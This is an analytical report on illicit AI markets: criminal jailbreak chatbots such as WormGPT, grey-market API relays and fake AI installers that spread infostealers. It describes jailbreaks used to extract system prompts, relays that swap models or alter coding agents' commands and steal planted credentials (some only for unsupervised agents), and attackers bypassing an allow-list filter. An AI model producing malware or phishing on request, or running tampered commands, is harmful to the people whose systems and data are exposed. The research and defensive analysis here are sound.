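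The three missing orders were among the expensive ones, so a high price was not a sign of an honest seller in this sample. If the researchers paid for one month of each subscription, those orders cost them a little over $400 at the advertised prices, about half of their total spending.

Reviews were not much help either. Lin and colleagues found no reports of scams on the pages selling the chatbots. Complaints about WormGPT, FraudGPT and two other services were in separate discussion threads, where a hurried buyer might not look. Buyers' difficulty in spotting scams fits the lemons argument.

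### How much WormGPT earned

Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments to two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used between July 20 and September 12, 2023. They valued the payments at $28,325 and called this revenue "staggering" in the paper's introduction, but the figure is almost certainly too high.

The payments came to 0.241 bitcoin and 2.41 ether. The paper values them at $26,783 and $1,542, which implies prices of about $111,000 per bitcoin and $640 per ether. That summer, a bitcoin never cost much more than $30,000, and an ether cost at least $1,500. The paper's figures are close to the prices of one bitcoin and one ether in October 2023, when the researchers finished collecting listings, so they may have reported the prices of the coins instead of the value of the payments. At that summer's prices, WormGPT received roughly $10,000 to $12,000, or $120 to $140 per payment, which is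 much closer to the advertised fee of €109 a month than the paper's total implies.

*WormGPT* (2026), by SOCRadar, a security company that monitors crime forums, dates the original WormGPT's closure to August 8, 2023. The payments continued for another five weeks, so either the developer kept taking money or some of it went to an imitator.

The sum is small for such a heavily publicized product, whoever received it. According to a news item relayed in *WormGPT* (Dissent, 2023), WormGPT's channel on the messaging app Telegram gained more than 5,000 subscribers in a week. Even if each of the 84 payments came from a different person, the buyers would equal fewer than 2% of those subscribers. WormGPT may have received payments at other addresses, but the gap is a good reason not to treat followers as customers.

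### Mostly OpenAI underneath

To find out which models the chatbots used, the researchers read the source code if the seller supplied it and monitored network traffic if the chatbot ran on a website. EscapeGPT's traffic, for example, contained the name of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and a label for a jailbreak.

For three services, these clues were inconclusive. The researchers therefore trained a program to recognize the writing of six candidate models, using about 15,000 sample replies. It was correct about 87% of the time in tests. The program could only identify a service's model as one of these six, even if the service used a different one, but its results agreed with the other clues.

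Lin and colleagues concluded that eight of the nine chatbots ran on OpenAI's models. Only FreedomGPT used an uncensored open-weight model.

| Service | Advertised price | Underlying model | Code that compiled | Readable phishing emails | Working phishing sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 65% | 87% | 33% |
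| Evil-GPT | $10 once | Davinci-003 | 57% | 93% | 20% |
| WolfGPT | $150 once | Davinci-002 | 52% | 100% | 13% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 27% | 13% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% | 13% | 13% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | 21% | 87% | 0% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | GPT-3.5 | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% | 0% | 27% |

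Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 were older OpenAI models that needed no jailbreak, and Lin and colleagues class them as uncensored. The code of WolfGPT and Evil-GPT passed requests to these models, so buyers of the two chatbots were paying criminals for access to an official OpenAI product.

OpenAI retired both models on January 4, 2024, which ended WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT. A buyer who paid $150 for WolfGPT when it appeared in July got at most six months' use. The websites behind BadGPT and EscapeGPT also closed, so by March only four of the nine chatbots still worked, although 24 of the 25 advertisements were still up. Dependence on a provider is therefore a risk for buyers as well as sellers, because a one-time payment buys access only while the provider keeps the model running.

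Free alternatives were easy to find. On Poe and FlowGPT, two sites where people build and share chatbots, Lin and colleagues found 198 public projects that would produce malicious material. They counted a project if at least one of its three replies to any test request was usable, which is a low bar. Of these, 174 used GPT-3.5 and only two used an uncensored model. The researchers recovered most of the jailbreaks the projects used, and found that publicly known jailbreaks could produce output very similar to the paid services'.

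### What the chatbots could do

The percentages in the table come from 31 requests, each sent three times. The researchers took the requests from the sellers' advertisements, so the tasks were ones the sellers had chosen to promote. The email and website scores are based on only five requests each.

Even on these terms, several products did badly. XXXGPT cost $90 a month, but only one in 20 of its replies contained code that a computer could compile without errors. Evil-GPT cost $10 in total and did far better. Lin and colleagues found no clear relationship between price and quality. Customers who had paid to avoid refusals also still got them, since BadGPT, CodeGPT and MakerGPT produced nothing for four out of five requests for a phishing site.

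Code that compiles may still be useless to an attacker. Two security professionals read 30 samples that had compiled and that antivirus scanners had not flagged, and found that 26 were malicious. The chatbots did much worse when the researchers asked for programs that would exploit two known vulnerabilities in a piece of call-center software. Of the 50 programs they produced, 22 compiled and none worked. Many of the 22 only printed a description of the vulnerability or fetched a web page about it. On a training system with deliberately simple weaknesses, seven of 39 programs succeeded.

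The chatbots' phishing emails were also less convincing than those written by people. In an online survey of 83 Americans, participants recognized 78% of the chatbots' phishing emails and 69% of those people wrote before GPT-3.5 came out. For websites, the figures were 73% and 58%. Participants were suspicious in general, and called more than a third of the genuine emails phishing. The survey also hid senders' addresses and links, which often reveal phishing.

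Lin and colleagues looked for the chatbots' output in real attacks and found none. This is weak evidence that criminals weren't using it, because a language model rarely writes the same thing twice and the comparison included only 71 real phishing emails. The quality results are also dated, because they cover models from 2022 and 2023. A wrapper around a 2026 model could presumably write a much better email.

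### WormGPT after WormGPT

The original WormGPT lasted about six weeks. According to SOCRadar, its developer closed it because of media attention, and the next day another seller was advertising Evil-GPT as the best alternative. Forum interest in criminal chatbots later declined, but sellers kept using the WormGPT name. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), an overview by another security company, calls the name a generic trademark for unrestricted AI and says the recent versions share no code with the original.

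Researchers at the security company Cato Networks examined two of these versions, which had appeared on a crime forum in October 2024 and February 2025. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reports that the earlier one used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and that the later one was a wrapper around Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI.

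The researchers sent both chatbots harmful requests and got answers. They then used jailbreaks to make the chatbots reveal their system prompts, the hidden instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. Xataka On's *Cybercriminals Are Selling Unfiltered AI Models* reports that one prompt included an instruction not to answer as "the standard Mixtral model". This strongly suggests that the chatbot was built on Mixtral, but a chatbot can misreport its instructions, and CyberScoop reported the link to the two companies only as likely.

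The Grok version is probably easier to shut down, because xAI could in theory recognize the seller's prompt and close the account.

Later in 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried a successor sold as WormGPT 4. It wrote a script to encrypt files and a matching ransom note. The sellers would not disclose which model they used. They charged $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access, so the lifetime offer saved money only if the service lasted at least five months, which is longer than the original WormGPT lasted.

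Unit 42 concluded that attackers are actively using such chatbots, but its tests show only that the chatbot writes malicious code on request. Unit 42 did not trace any attack to the chatbot and called some of its output rudimentary. The best evidence of customers was a Telegram channel with 571 subscribers, but most of WormGPT's subscribers in 2023 do not seem to have paid.

SOCRadar is one of the few companies to have described a purchase from start to finish. In 2026, it paid in cryptocurrency for a chatbot that used the WormGPT name, and got access through Telegram within about an hour. An automated assistant handled most of the sale, and a person with limited English supplied the payment details. The chatbot refused no requests but was "mediocre at best". The first program it produced was publicly available on the web, and its ransomware hardly worked.

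Unlike the 2023 orders that never arrived, this one was delivered, so a seller does sometimes deliver. One purchase can't show that sellers have become more honest, particularly since SOCRadar thinks some of the public sites using the name may be outright scams.

### Kriminal, Luciferus and untested advertisements

ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* (August 2026) found that the chatbot Kriminal is essentially a jailbreak of other companies' models, reached through their APIs, though its sellers advertise it as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". The website's code listed Grok as the main model and models from Mistral and Meta for special tasks. Kriminal also offered Claude at a higher price per message, but the code did not show how it got access.

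The list of suppliers in the code is better evidence than a chatbot's description of itself, because the operators had no obvious reason to fake the list. When ThreatDown questioned the chatbot, it answered that it was Grok 4, but the code listed versions of Grok 3. One of the two was out of date or wrong, and ThreatDown rightly treats such answers as only suggestive.

Kriminal claimed on its homepage to have more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. If both figures were true, the average user had sent about eight messages, which looks more like curiosity than regular use. According to SiliconANGLE, xAI's terms forbid jailbreaking its model and reselling the output, but the providers had not said whether they had closed the accounts behind Kriminal.

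Luciferus appeared on a crime forum in late August 2026. According to *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026), researchers at the security company Sophos sent it one request, for a simple program to control someone else's computer, and received code that they did not run. The seller claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos suspected, with low confidence, that it was a version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen.

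The forum advertisement and the Luciferus website also listed different prices and names for the subscriptions. Sophos did not explain the discrepancy. It may just be carelessness, but a customer would have reason to wonder whether the same people ran both.

Other products are known mainly from their sellers' claims. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (August 2026) describes MessiahGPT, whose operator claims to have trained a model from scratch without any ethical limits, and APEX AI, which supposedly plans a complete attack from the name of a target's website. Trellix, also a security company, says it could not verify these claims, although it describes APEX AI in a heading as "nation-state-grade". It also lists a DarkGPT. The DarkGPT that Lin and colleagues tested stopped working in January 2024, so the one Trellix lists is either a rebuilt service or a different one with the same name.

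| Product | Advertised price | What researchers tested | What they could not confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT 4 | $50 a month | A few requests for malicious code and text | The underlying model |
| KawaiiGPT | Free | Installation and a few similar requests | The number of users and the claim to a custom model |
| Kriminal | $12.99 to $99 a month | The website's code and the chatbot's answers about itself | The number of users and the source of its Claude access |
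| Luciferus | $22 to $75 a month | One request, without running the resulting code | The size, origin and performance of the model |
| MessiahGPT | From $8 a month | Nothing beyond the advertisement and the website | The model and the quality of its answers |
| APEX AI | $100 a month | Nothing on the planning service itself | Whether it can plan a real attack |

Security companies sell protection against the threats they describe, which gives them a reason to make a new chatbot sound alarming. ThreatDown's article comes with an advertisement that reads "You have six months to prepare." Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* describes a screen recording of Xanthorox, another much-discussed chatbot, as an advertising stunt and says that alarmist posts on security blogs added to the chatbot's mystique.

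Their reports are still useful for establishing simple facts, such as whether a service exists, answers a harmful request or runs on a particular model. The repeated finding that criminal chatbots are mostly wrappers is especially credible because it makes the products less frightening. The reports are much weaker evidence of how many criminals use these chatbots or how often buyers get cheated, because companies choose products that will interest readers and have little to write about when a seller delivers nothing.

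### Services that call themselves security tools

Some sellers present an unrestricted chatbot as a tool for penetration testing, where a company pays someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. KawaiiGPT's website calls it a "Cyber Pentesting Waifu" (a waifu is a fictional girlfriend, usually from anime). APEX AI has a "Pentest Mode" that supposedly produces checklists based on professional standards. It also has a mode that plans an attack through to the release of ransomware.

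A seller can add a label like this for free, so it is weak evidence of who uses the product. Neither description mentions checking that the customer has permission to attack the target. Unit 42 classes KawaiiGPT as malicious because of what it will produce, but a penetration tester might ask for some of the same output. KawaiiGPT is free, takes less than five minutes to set up and, according to its developer, has over 500 registered users.

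When an honest tester uses KawaiiGPT, the main danger is to the client. The developer says it is a custom model, but a progress report to users mentioned Grok and Claude, and the quick installation also suggests that the model runs on someone else's server. If it does, a tester who pastes in details of a client's network may be sending them to strangers.

A chatbot sold openly may still serve unlawful purposes or have poor security. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) reports that Google indexes Kriminal's website, which has a public price list and an ordinary-looking checkout. An advertisement on a crime forum also doesn't make a product purely criminal. Lin and colleagues counted FreedomGPT among their malicious services partly because it was listed on a hacking forum, but it also had a public website and a general promise to answer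 questions without judging the user.

A more useful distinction is whether the buyer can identify the seller. The Palo Alto start-up that sells an altered GLM-5.3 has a known location, and its customers could complain to it or sue it. Kriminal's customers pay in cryptocurrency through a service that does not check anybody's identity, so they would have trouble finding out whom to complain to.

### Leaks of customers' data

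Buyers who get a working chatbot can still lose their privacy. On February 10, 2026, someone posted what they said was the user database of a public website operating under the WormGPT name. The website had no verifiable connection to the original developer. SOCRadar reports that the database covered more than 19,000 users and included email addresses, subscription records and payment data.

The leak is probably genuine, but nobody has confirmed it. Zimmermann reports in *Alleged WormGPT breach exposes 19,000 user records, researchers say* that the news site Cybernews thought a sample looked consistent with real records, and that the operators had not commented. The 19,000 users were also not necessarily all paying customers, and some were presumably curious people, journalists or security researchers rather than criminals.

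Customers of lawful AI services have suffered similar or worse leaks. In April 2026, My Lovely AI, a site for sexual role-play and images, exposed the data of more than 100,000 users, including their prompts, according to Have I Been Pwned's *My Lovely AI Data Breach*. OmniGPT, an aggregator that gives customers access to several companies' models through one account, reportedly lost over 34 million lines of conversation in a breach (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* that another aggregator left a database with more than 18 million files open on the internet.

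Nobody knows how many criminal chatbots exist, and their operators have little reason to announce a breach, so these cases don't show that such services leak more often than other small AI companies. A leak could do more harm to their customers, however. A customer of My Lovely AI may be embarrassed, but someone on a list of WormGPT users could also face blackmail or questions from an employer or the police, and can hardly ask the seller for compensation.

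## Test purchases of resold access

Relays mostly serve people who want an ordinary model but can't buy it in their country or can't afford it. Researchers have tested relays more carefully than criminal chatbots, partly because testers can send the same questions to the official service and compare the answers.

### Why people use relays

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) reports that relays, which Chinese developers call "transfer stations", have customers including professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists. Anthropic blocks access from China and asks new users for a foreign phone number and credit card. Since April 2026, it has also required some of them to pass an identity check. A relay's customers can avoid all of these restrictions and pay with a Chinese payment app.

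Qian reports that agents travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people to pass the identity checks in person. Criminals could later use those people's faces and documents to open fraudulent bank accounts. This part of the article relies on informal conversations and desk research, so it is weak evidence of how often the recruiting happens.

Qian argues that each new control on access has produced a new way around it. That seems right as a description of the market, but Qian gives no figures for relay use before and after any control, so the article can't show how many customers relays gain from a region block or an identity check.

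Price also attracts customers, including some who could buy from the provider. *free tokens for sale* (2026), a report by the login software company Okta, found relays advertising in English on criminal forums, though the Chinese-language trade appeared to be much larger. Lifting region blocks would probably shrink the trade but not end it, because an official subscription would still cost several times as much as a relay.

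Relays don't remove refusals, so evidence about them is mainly relevant to access restrictions. Criminals are a partial exception. The attackers in the NCSC's November warning may have used resellers because the provider sees the relay's account instead of theirs.

### What happens to a request

Suppose a developer in Shanghai uses a coding agent, a program that lets a model read files and run commands on their computer. The developer sets the agent to contact a relay instead of Anthropic, so the relay's operator has four chances to interfere.

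| Stage | What an honest relay does | What a dishonest relay can do |
|---|---|---|
| The request arrives | Reads it in order to forward it | Copies the prompt, the source code and any passwords in it |
| The relay forwards it | Sends it unchanged to the model the customer chose | Adds hidden instructions or chooses a cheaper model |
| The answer comes back | Passes it on unchanged | Changes the text, or a command that the agent will run |
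| The relay charges for it | Reports the provider's count of the text processed | Reports a higher count |

Encryption does not prevent any of this. It protects the connection from the developer to the relay and a second connection from the relay to the provider, but the relay has to decrypt the request in between. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) explains that no major provider is known to sign the commands its models issue, so the developer can't tell an altered command from a genuine one.

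A request may also pass through several relays. In Crosley's example, a small reseller buys from a larger one, which uses a commercial routing service, which contacts the company running the model. The customer knows only the small reseller. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* notes that one dishonest relay can alter a command without the others detecting it, so an honest seller may pass on tampered answers.

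### Where the cheap access comes from

Like the providers, relays charge by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a word. Qian found that they usually charge 1 yuan for tokens officially priced at $1, a discount of about 85%. Okta reports discounts of 70% to 90%, and one seller that offered 85% to 95%.

Some offers are even cheaper. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Willison, 2026) summarizes an investigation by Matt Lenhard. An excerpt that skybrian posted under the same title mentions a package with $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. The buyer paid about 0.13 yuan, or 2 cents, per dollar of usage, which Lenhard mistakenly describes as $0.13 of usage per dollar spent.

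Sellers can offer such prices because they often pay little or nothing for the access. Some of their methods mainly break the provider's rules. A seller may split one flat-rate subscription among several customers, resell other people's unused quota, or use discounts for students and companies. Others open many accounts to collect free trial credit. Okta examined the records of an AI video company with a free trial and found more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from only 251 internet addresses.

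The seller that charged 5% to 15% said openly that it pooled accounts with free credit from a cloud provider. Its operators had left exposed a status page that listed 881 users. Another relay, which claimed to use credit meant for start-ups, had fewer than 1,000 users. Both were small, but two relays that happened to expose their records are a poor guide to the size of the others.

Other sellers use stolen access. Some pay with stolen cards, or pay with their own and then dispute the charge. Some route their customers' requests through a company's unprotected customer-support chatbot, so the company pays for them. Criminals also take over the AI accounts or servers of people who may never have used a relay, a practice security researchers call "LLMjacking". Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) describes a software architect who was billed $25,000 for use he had not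 authorized, and an organization that was billed nearly $1 million.

Passwords for AI services, known as API keys, often leak because developers leave them inside apps. In *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, Fishbein (2026) reports finding 647 keys in an archive of files submitted for malware scanning, including 37 in a single cracked dictionary app. But about 99.5% of the keys no longer worked, probably because providers look for leaked keys and cancel them. Fishbein considers badly protected servers a more lasting source of access. Their owners often don't notice the extra use, and at least one criminal operation sells subscriptions to a service that runs on such servers.

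Nobody has measured how much of the supply is stolen. Qian says the share is hard to verify, and a customer cannot tell whether a cheap answer came from a free trial or a stolen account.

Relays may also earn money by selling their customers' conversations, which are useful for training other models. Several Chinese developers told Qian that relays make their real profit this way. Qian found no proof that relays do this systematically, and *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* notes that Qian's article relies largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence. SOCRadar found collections of Claude's reasoning on Hugging Face that appear to come from relays. The claim is plausible, but a test purchase can't show whether it is true, because a relay can copy a conversation without changing the answer.

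### Whether customers get the model they pay for

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for relays in the code that researchers publish with their papers, because it often includes the address of the service they used. They found 17 relays, which they call shadow APIs, in the code of 187 papers. They could not verify who ran 15 of the 17. Four had closed before the study ended.

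The team then bought access to three popular relays and tested eight models at each in late 2025, 24 endpoints in total. To identify the models, they sent a standard set of questions and compared the replies with those of known models, a method called fingerprinting. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model.

In a test on six endpoints that the researchers set up themselves, the method was right 96% of the time and wrongly failed honest endpoints 3% of the time. At that rate, fewer than one of the 24 would fail by mistake. But a count from the study's results shows that the 11 failures are of very different kinds.

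| Closest match | Endpoints | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A small open-weight model from another company | 4 | GPT-4o-mini matched Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B |
| An older or non-reasoning model from the same company | 3 | DeepSeek's reasoning model matched its ordinary chat model |
| A newer or larger model from the same company | 4 | GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5 |

A dishonest relay has no obvious reason to supply GPT-5 to a customer who paid for GPT-5-mini, so the results for the four endpoints in the last row look more like test errors or careless routing than fraud.

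Two of the four in the first row are also doubtful. At two relays, the closest match for GPT-5 was GLM-4-9B, a small and fairly old model. Yet both endpoints scored within 8 percentage points of the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-7B, which is only slightly smaller than GLM-4-9B, scored 3% on the same test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can perform like the original on standard tests, but GLM-4-9B was probably too weak to do so. Either the fingerprint was wrong or the relays were sending different requests to different models.

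In the study's best-known result, Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service but only about 37% through each of the three relays. Qian cites this as evidence of model swapping and says the researchers audited 17 relays, although they tested only three. But the fingerprints identified the right model at all three. Zhang and colleagues think the relays may have supplied the real Gemini with its reasoning turned off or sharply reduced to save money. The relays' nearly identical scores could also mean they shared a supplier, but nobody has confirmed either explanation.

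Zhang and colleagues treat a difference in scores only as evidence of inconsistency. A fingerprint that matches another model is evidence of substitution but not proof, and it does not show that the seller meant to deceive anyone. Whatever the cause, a customer who relied on the medical answers would have been badly served.

The 45.83% failure rate may not hold for relays in general. Three relays are too few to represent the market, and their failure rates ranged from two of eight models to five of eight.

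In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed a cheaper test that repeatedly asks a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colors. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so a relay fails if its choices differ too much from those of the official service. The test uses 250 requests, which cost less than 5 cents for each of the four models they priced. It detected most substitutions among 16 models, but some models also failed when only their settings or hidden instructions had changed. A failure can therefore alert a customer to a difference, but it doesn't establish that the relay has swapped the model.

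### Prices, refusals and padded bills

A newer audit, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), covered more relays. The researchers tested 20 that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, using questions that the official models could answer and cheaper ones often could not. They repeated most of the tests 11 to 18 days later.

In the first round, seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave significantly different answers from the official service for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. If price made no difference, a gap this large would appear about 7% of the time, so the evidence that cheaper relays are worse is suggestive but not strong. Zhang and colleagues had found no link between price and accuracy and claimed to have refuted the idea that higher prices mean better service, but they tested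 only 24 endpoints at three relays, far too few to refute it.

At two cheap relays, Claude Opus 5 got about 41% of the questions right, compared with 99% to 100% through Anthropic. Three of the ten cheap relays showed no clear difference in the first round, but the test could miss a partial substitution. When Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that used the cheaper GPT-6 Luna for a quarter of the answers it sold as Astra's, the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time.

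In the second round, one relay may have been substituting an older model for some requests. It charged official prices and had passed the first round, but it sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded and at other times answered the same question correctly. A customer who had tested the relay two weeks earlier would have had no warning.

Relays can also make refusals more common. One relay refused 29 of 135 harmless requests to Claude, while the official service refused only 1. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tried to jailbreak Gemini-2.5-flash. In one attack, answers from the official model scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while answers from the relays scored about 0.67. A customer hoping for a less restricted model could end up with one that is more restricted than the official version.

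Wu and colleagues also checked the bills. For one short question, the official service counted 36 input tokens, while three relays reported more than 4,400. The relays may have been adding long hidden instructions to every request or inventing the tokens. The researchers could see their account balance at one of the three, and that relay had charged them for the extra tokens. A low price per token can therefore be misleading, especially for people who ask short questions.

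The audit probably covered the more respectable part of the market, because Wu and colleagues chose relays with an English interface that accepted credit cards or PayPal and excluded any that required cryptocurrency. They also did not name the relays, so readers can't tell whether some had the providers' permission.

### Tampering and theft

Wrong models and padded bills cost customers money, but a relay can do more harm by attacking their computers. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid relays bought through online marketplaces and shops, and 400 free ones from public communities. They call these services routers. They connected a coding agent to each one inside an isolated test system, ran every command that came back and watched what happened. They also planted passwords for Amazon's cloud service and the key to a cryptocurrency wallet where the relays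 could see them, to find out whether anyone would use them.

Nine relays changed a command so it would run an attacker's code or install the attacker's software. Somebody used the planted Amazon credentials after they had passed through 17 relays, and one relay emptied the wallet, which held less than $50. Crosley, who read the full study, gives these figures separately for paid and free relays. The 95% confidence intervals in the table are calculated from those counts.

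| Behavior | Paid relays (28) | 95% interval | Free relays (400) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code | 1 (3.6%) | 0.1% to 18% | 8 (2.0%) | 0.9% to 3.9% |
| Planted Amazon credential used | 0 | 0% to 12% | 17 (4.3%) | 2.5% to 6.7% |
| Planted wallet emptied | 0 | 0% to 12% | 1 (0.3%) | Under 0.1% to 1.4% |

The figures for paid relays are very uncertain. One case in 28 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in a thousand to nearly one in five. The absence of credential theft among the paid relays is also weak evidence that they are safer than the free ones. If both had the same rate of theft, a sample of 28 paid relays would still contain no cases about 30% of the time.

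Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the relays are not an independent random sample. Liu and colleagues collected them mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the same person may run several. The percentages are also shares of relays, not of customers. As with cracked software, the risk to a typical customer depends on which relays people use most.

The counts in different rows may overlap, because one free relay could have both inserted code and stolen a credential. Between 17 free relays (if the rows overlap completely) and 26 (if they don't overlap at all) showed at least one of these behaviors, or 4.3% to 6.5% of the free relays.

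Some relays hid their malicious behavior. One began inserting malicious commands only after 50 requests. Another inserted them only when an agent was running unsupervised on projects in either of two programming languages. The researchers may have missed other relays whose triggers their tests did not set off. They could detect credential theft only if somebody used the stolen credential, so a relay that stored credentials without using them would have looked honest.

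The credential figures could also be too high. Liu and colleagues counted any later use of an Amazon credential, which could include just checking whether it worked. If a request passed through several relays, the thief may not have run the one the researchers dealt with.

Wu and colleagues confirmed no malicious additions in 3,332 answers to requests for code and installation help. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' result. The first round covered 19 relays, and at the rate Liu and colleagues found, an average of only 0.4 relays in 19 would insert code. The requests were also separate questions, and nobody ran the commands in the answers, so they would not have triggered an attack aimed at unsupervised agents.

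### Decoys and unsupervised agents

An honest relay can still be dangerous if its suppliers are dishonest. To study this, Liu and colleagues leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in chat groups that relay operators use. Strangers used the key to generate 100 million tokens. The researchers couldn't always tell whether they were relay operators, their customers or somebody else. But whoever controls a shared account may be able to see the work of everybody who uses it, and this key exposed more than seven coding sessions.

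The team also set up decoy relays with weak security on 20 web domains and 20 other internet addresses, and recorded more than 40,000 unauthorized attempts to access them. Other people later began routing coding agents' traffic through the decoys, which processed about 2 billion tokens. The researchers saw 440 coding sessions from 398 projects or computers, and the traffic contained 99 passwords or other credentials. The users presumably did not know that their work was passing through the researchers' servers.

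In 401 of the 440 sessions (91%), the agent had permission to run commands without asking, which makes a dishonest relay much more dangerous. If a chatbot's answer includes a malicious command, the user has to copy and run it before it does any damage. An agent that asks for approval gives the user a chance to notice something odd, although a busy developer may approve the command anyway. An unsupervised agent runs it immediately, often with access to the user's files and passwords. The researchers could have run their own commands in those 401 sessions without any special technique.

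The 91% figure comes from traffic to a set of badly protected relays, so it can't be applied to all developers. But it does show that some people run unsupervised agents through untrusted relays, which is the most dangerous way to use a relay.

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four popular coding agents with altered answers, and none of them stopped an attack without additional safeguards. Liu and colleagues tried a filter that allowed only downloads from approved websites and installation of approved software. It blocked every simple attack in their tests and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. Attackers who knew about the filter could get around it every time, for example by putting their code on an approved website.

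Liu and colleagues recommend that providers sign each command, so that an agent can reject any command a relay has changed. Signatures would not stop a relay from stealing passwords, because the relay reads the request before the provider receives it.

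## Incident reports: malware in fake and cracked AI software

Unlike a relay, an AI application from an unofficial source runs on the user's own computer. Most of the evidence on malicious applications comes from incident reports, in which security companies describe attacks they have found. These reports are good evidence of how infections happen, but much weaker evidence of how many people are infected or whether victims sought the program because of a restriction.

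### From an advertisement to stolen passwords

From mid-2024, criminals advertised fake AI video generators on Facebook and, less often, on LinkedIn. Ion, Joven and Gupta (2025), in *Text-to-Malware*, traced one infection from start to finish for Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The infection began with a Facebook ad for "Luma Dream AI Machine", an imitation of the video generator Luma AI.

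The victim clicked the ad and reached a website that looked like any other video generator, with a choice of tools and a button to start for free. After the victim entered a request, the site displayed a loading bar for a few seconds and then a download button. The site used no AI, and the download was a file already on the server, unrelated to the request.

The malware came in a ZIP archive containing what looked like a video. The file had a video icon and ".mp4" in its name, but a row of invisible characters pushed its real extension, ".exe", out of sight. Opening the file unpacked the malware and displayed an error message. The message was probably meant to make victims try again, because the malware started only on the second attempt.

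The malware then set itself to run whenever Windows started. One component recorded keystrokes, and another checked for 48 browser extensions, including password managers and cryptocurrency wallets. Across the campaign, the malware stole passwords, session cookies, credit card details and Facebook data and sent them to the criminals through Telegram.

Other security companies found much the same trick. *New Noodlophile Stealer Distributes Via Fake AI Video Generation Platforms* (Uzan, 2025) describes sites that asked visitors to upload pictures and then gave them an infostealer instead of a video. The security company Check Point investigated a fake version of Kling AI, another video generator. *The Sting of Fake Kling* (Hořejší, 2025) reports that this malware watched for windows with the names of banks or cryptocurrency exchanges in their titles and took screenshots of them. The one visible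 clue for victims was that Windows still listed the supposed picture as an "Application".

Uzan, who works for the security company Morphisec, thinks these victims were more trusting than people who download pirated software or game cheats. The victims were mostly creators and small businesses trying out a new technology. Price may have played some role, since the videos were offered for free, but nobody had promised them a model without limits or refusals.

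Ion and colleagues found that the campaign used more than 30 fake websites and thousands of ads. In the European Union, a sample of just over 120 ads had a total reach of 2.3 million users, and five ads accounted for almost half of that. Reach is an estimate of how many accounts saw an ad at least once, so someone who saw three of the ads may be counted three times in the total.

Ion and colleagues warn that reach is not the number of victims, and the two could differ greatly. As an illustration with invented figures, if one viewer in 100 clicked and one visitor in 20 ran the file twice, the reach of 2.3 million would produce 1,150 infections. At rates of one in 1,000 and one in 100, it would produce 23.

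### Famous names

On April 24, 2026, DeepSeek previewed its V4 model. Within hours, somebody had set up a GitHub page with DeepSeek's logo and real benchmark scores that offered a fake installer. Microsoft, which described the case in June, saw the first victim download the file about four hours later. The file contained a program that installed Vidar, a widely used infostealer.

DeepSeek had an official page for V4 on Hugging Face but had not published a V4 repository on GitHub, so the criminals put up a fake one. This lure had little to do with model restrictions. Four days later, a GitHub search for "DeepSeek V4 install" returned only the malicious repository. On Google, the fake and two copies of it took three of the top four places in a search for the model's weights on GitHub.

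Attackers have also targeted developers with fake installation pages for Gemini CLI and Claude Code, Google's and Anthropic's coding agents. The security company EclecticIQ found a campaign that had been pushing such pages up search results since early March 2026. According to SC Media's *Fake AI tool websites used to steal developer data*, the pages closely copied the official instructions but gave a command that loaded an infostealer when run. The malware took passwords and session cookies from browsers and from workplace programs such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. Developers also install the real Claude Code with a command, so this step would not have looked odd.

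*Fake Claude Code, Real Malware* (Vincent and Rousseau, 2026) tracks another campaign across 88 domains that impersonated Claude Code and other tools, including Google's research assistant NotebookLM.

Attackers can also disguise malware as an AI product that doesn't exist. Microsoft describes a campaign that used a fictitious "Awesome AI Windows plugin" to target more than 66,000 devices in a single run on March 13, 2026. The attack probably started on free movie streaming sites, where pop-ups claimed that the plugin would help people watch high-quality videos for free. The people targeted were therefore probably looking for free films, not unrestricted AI.

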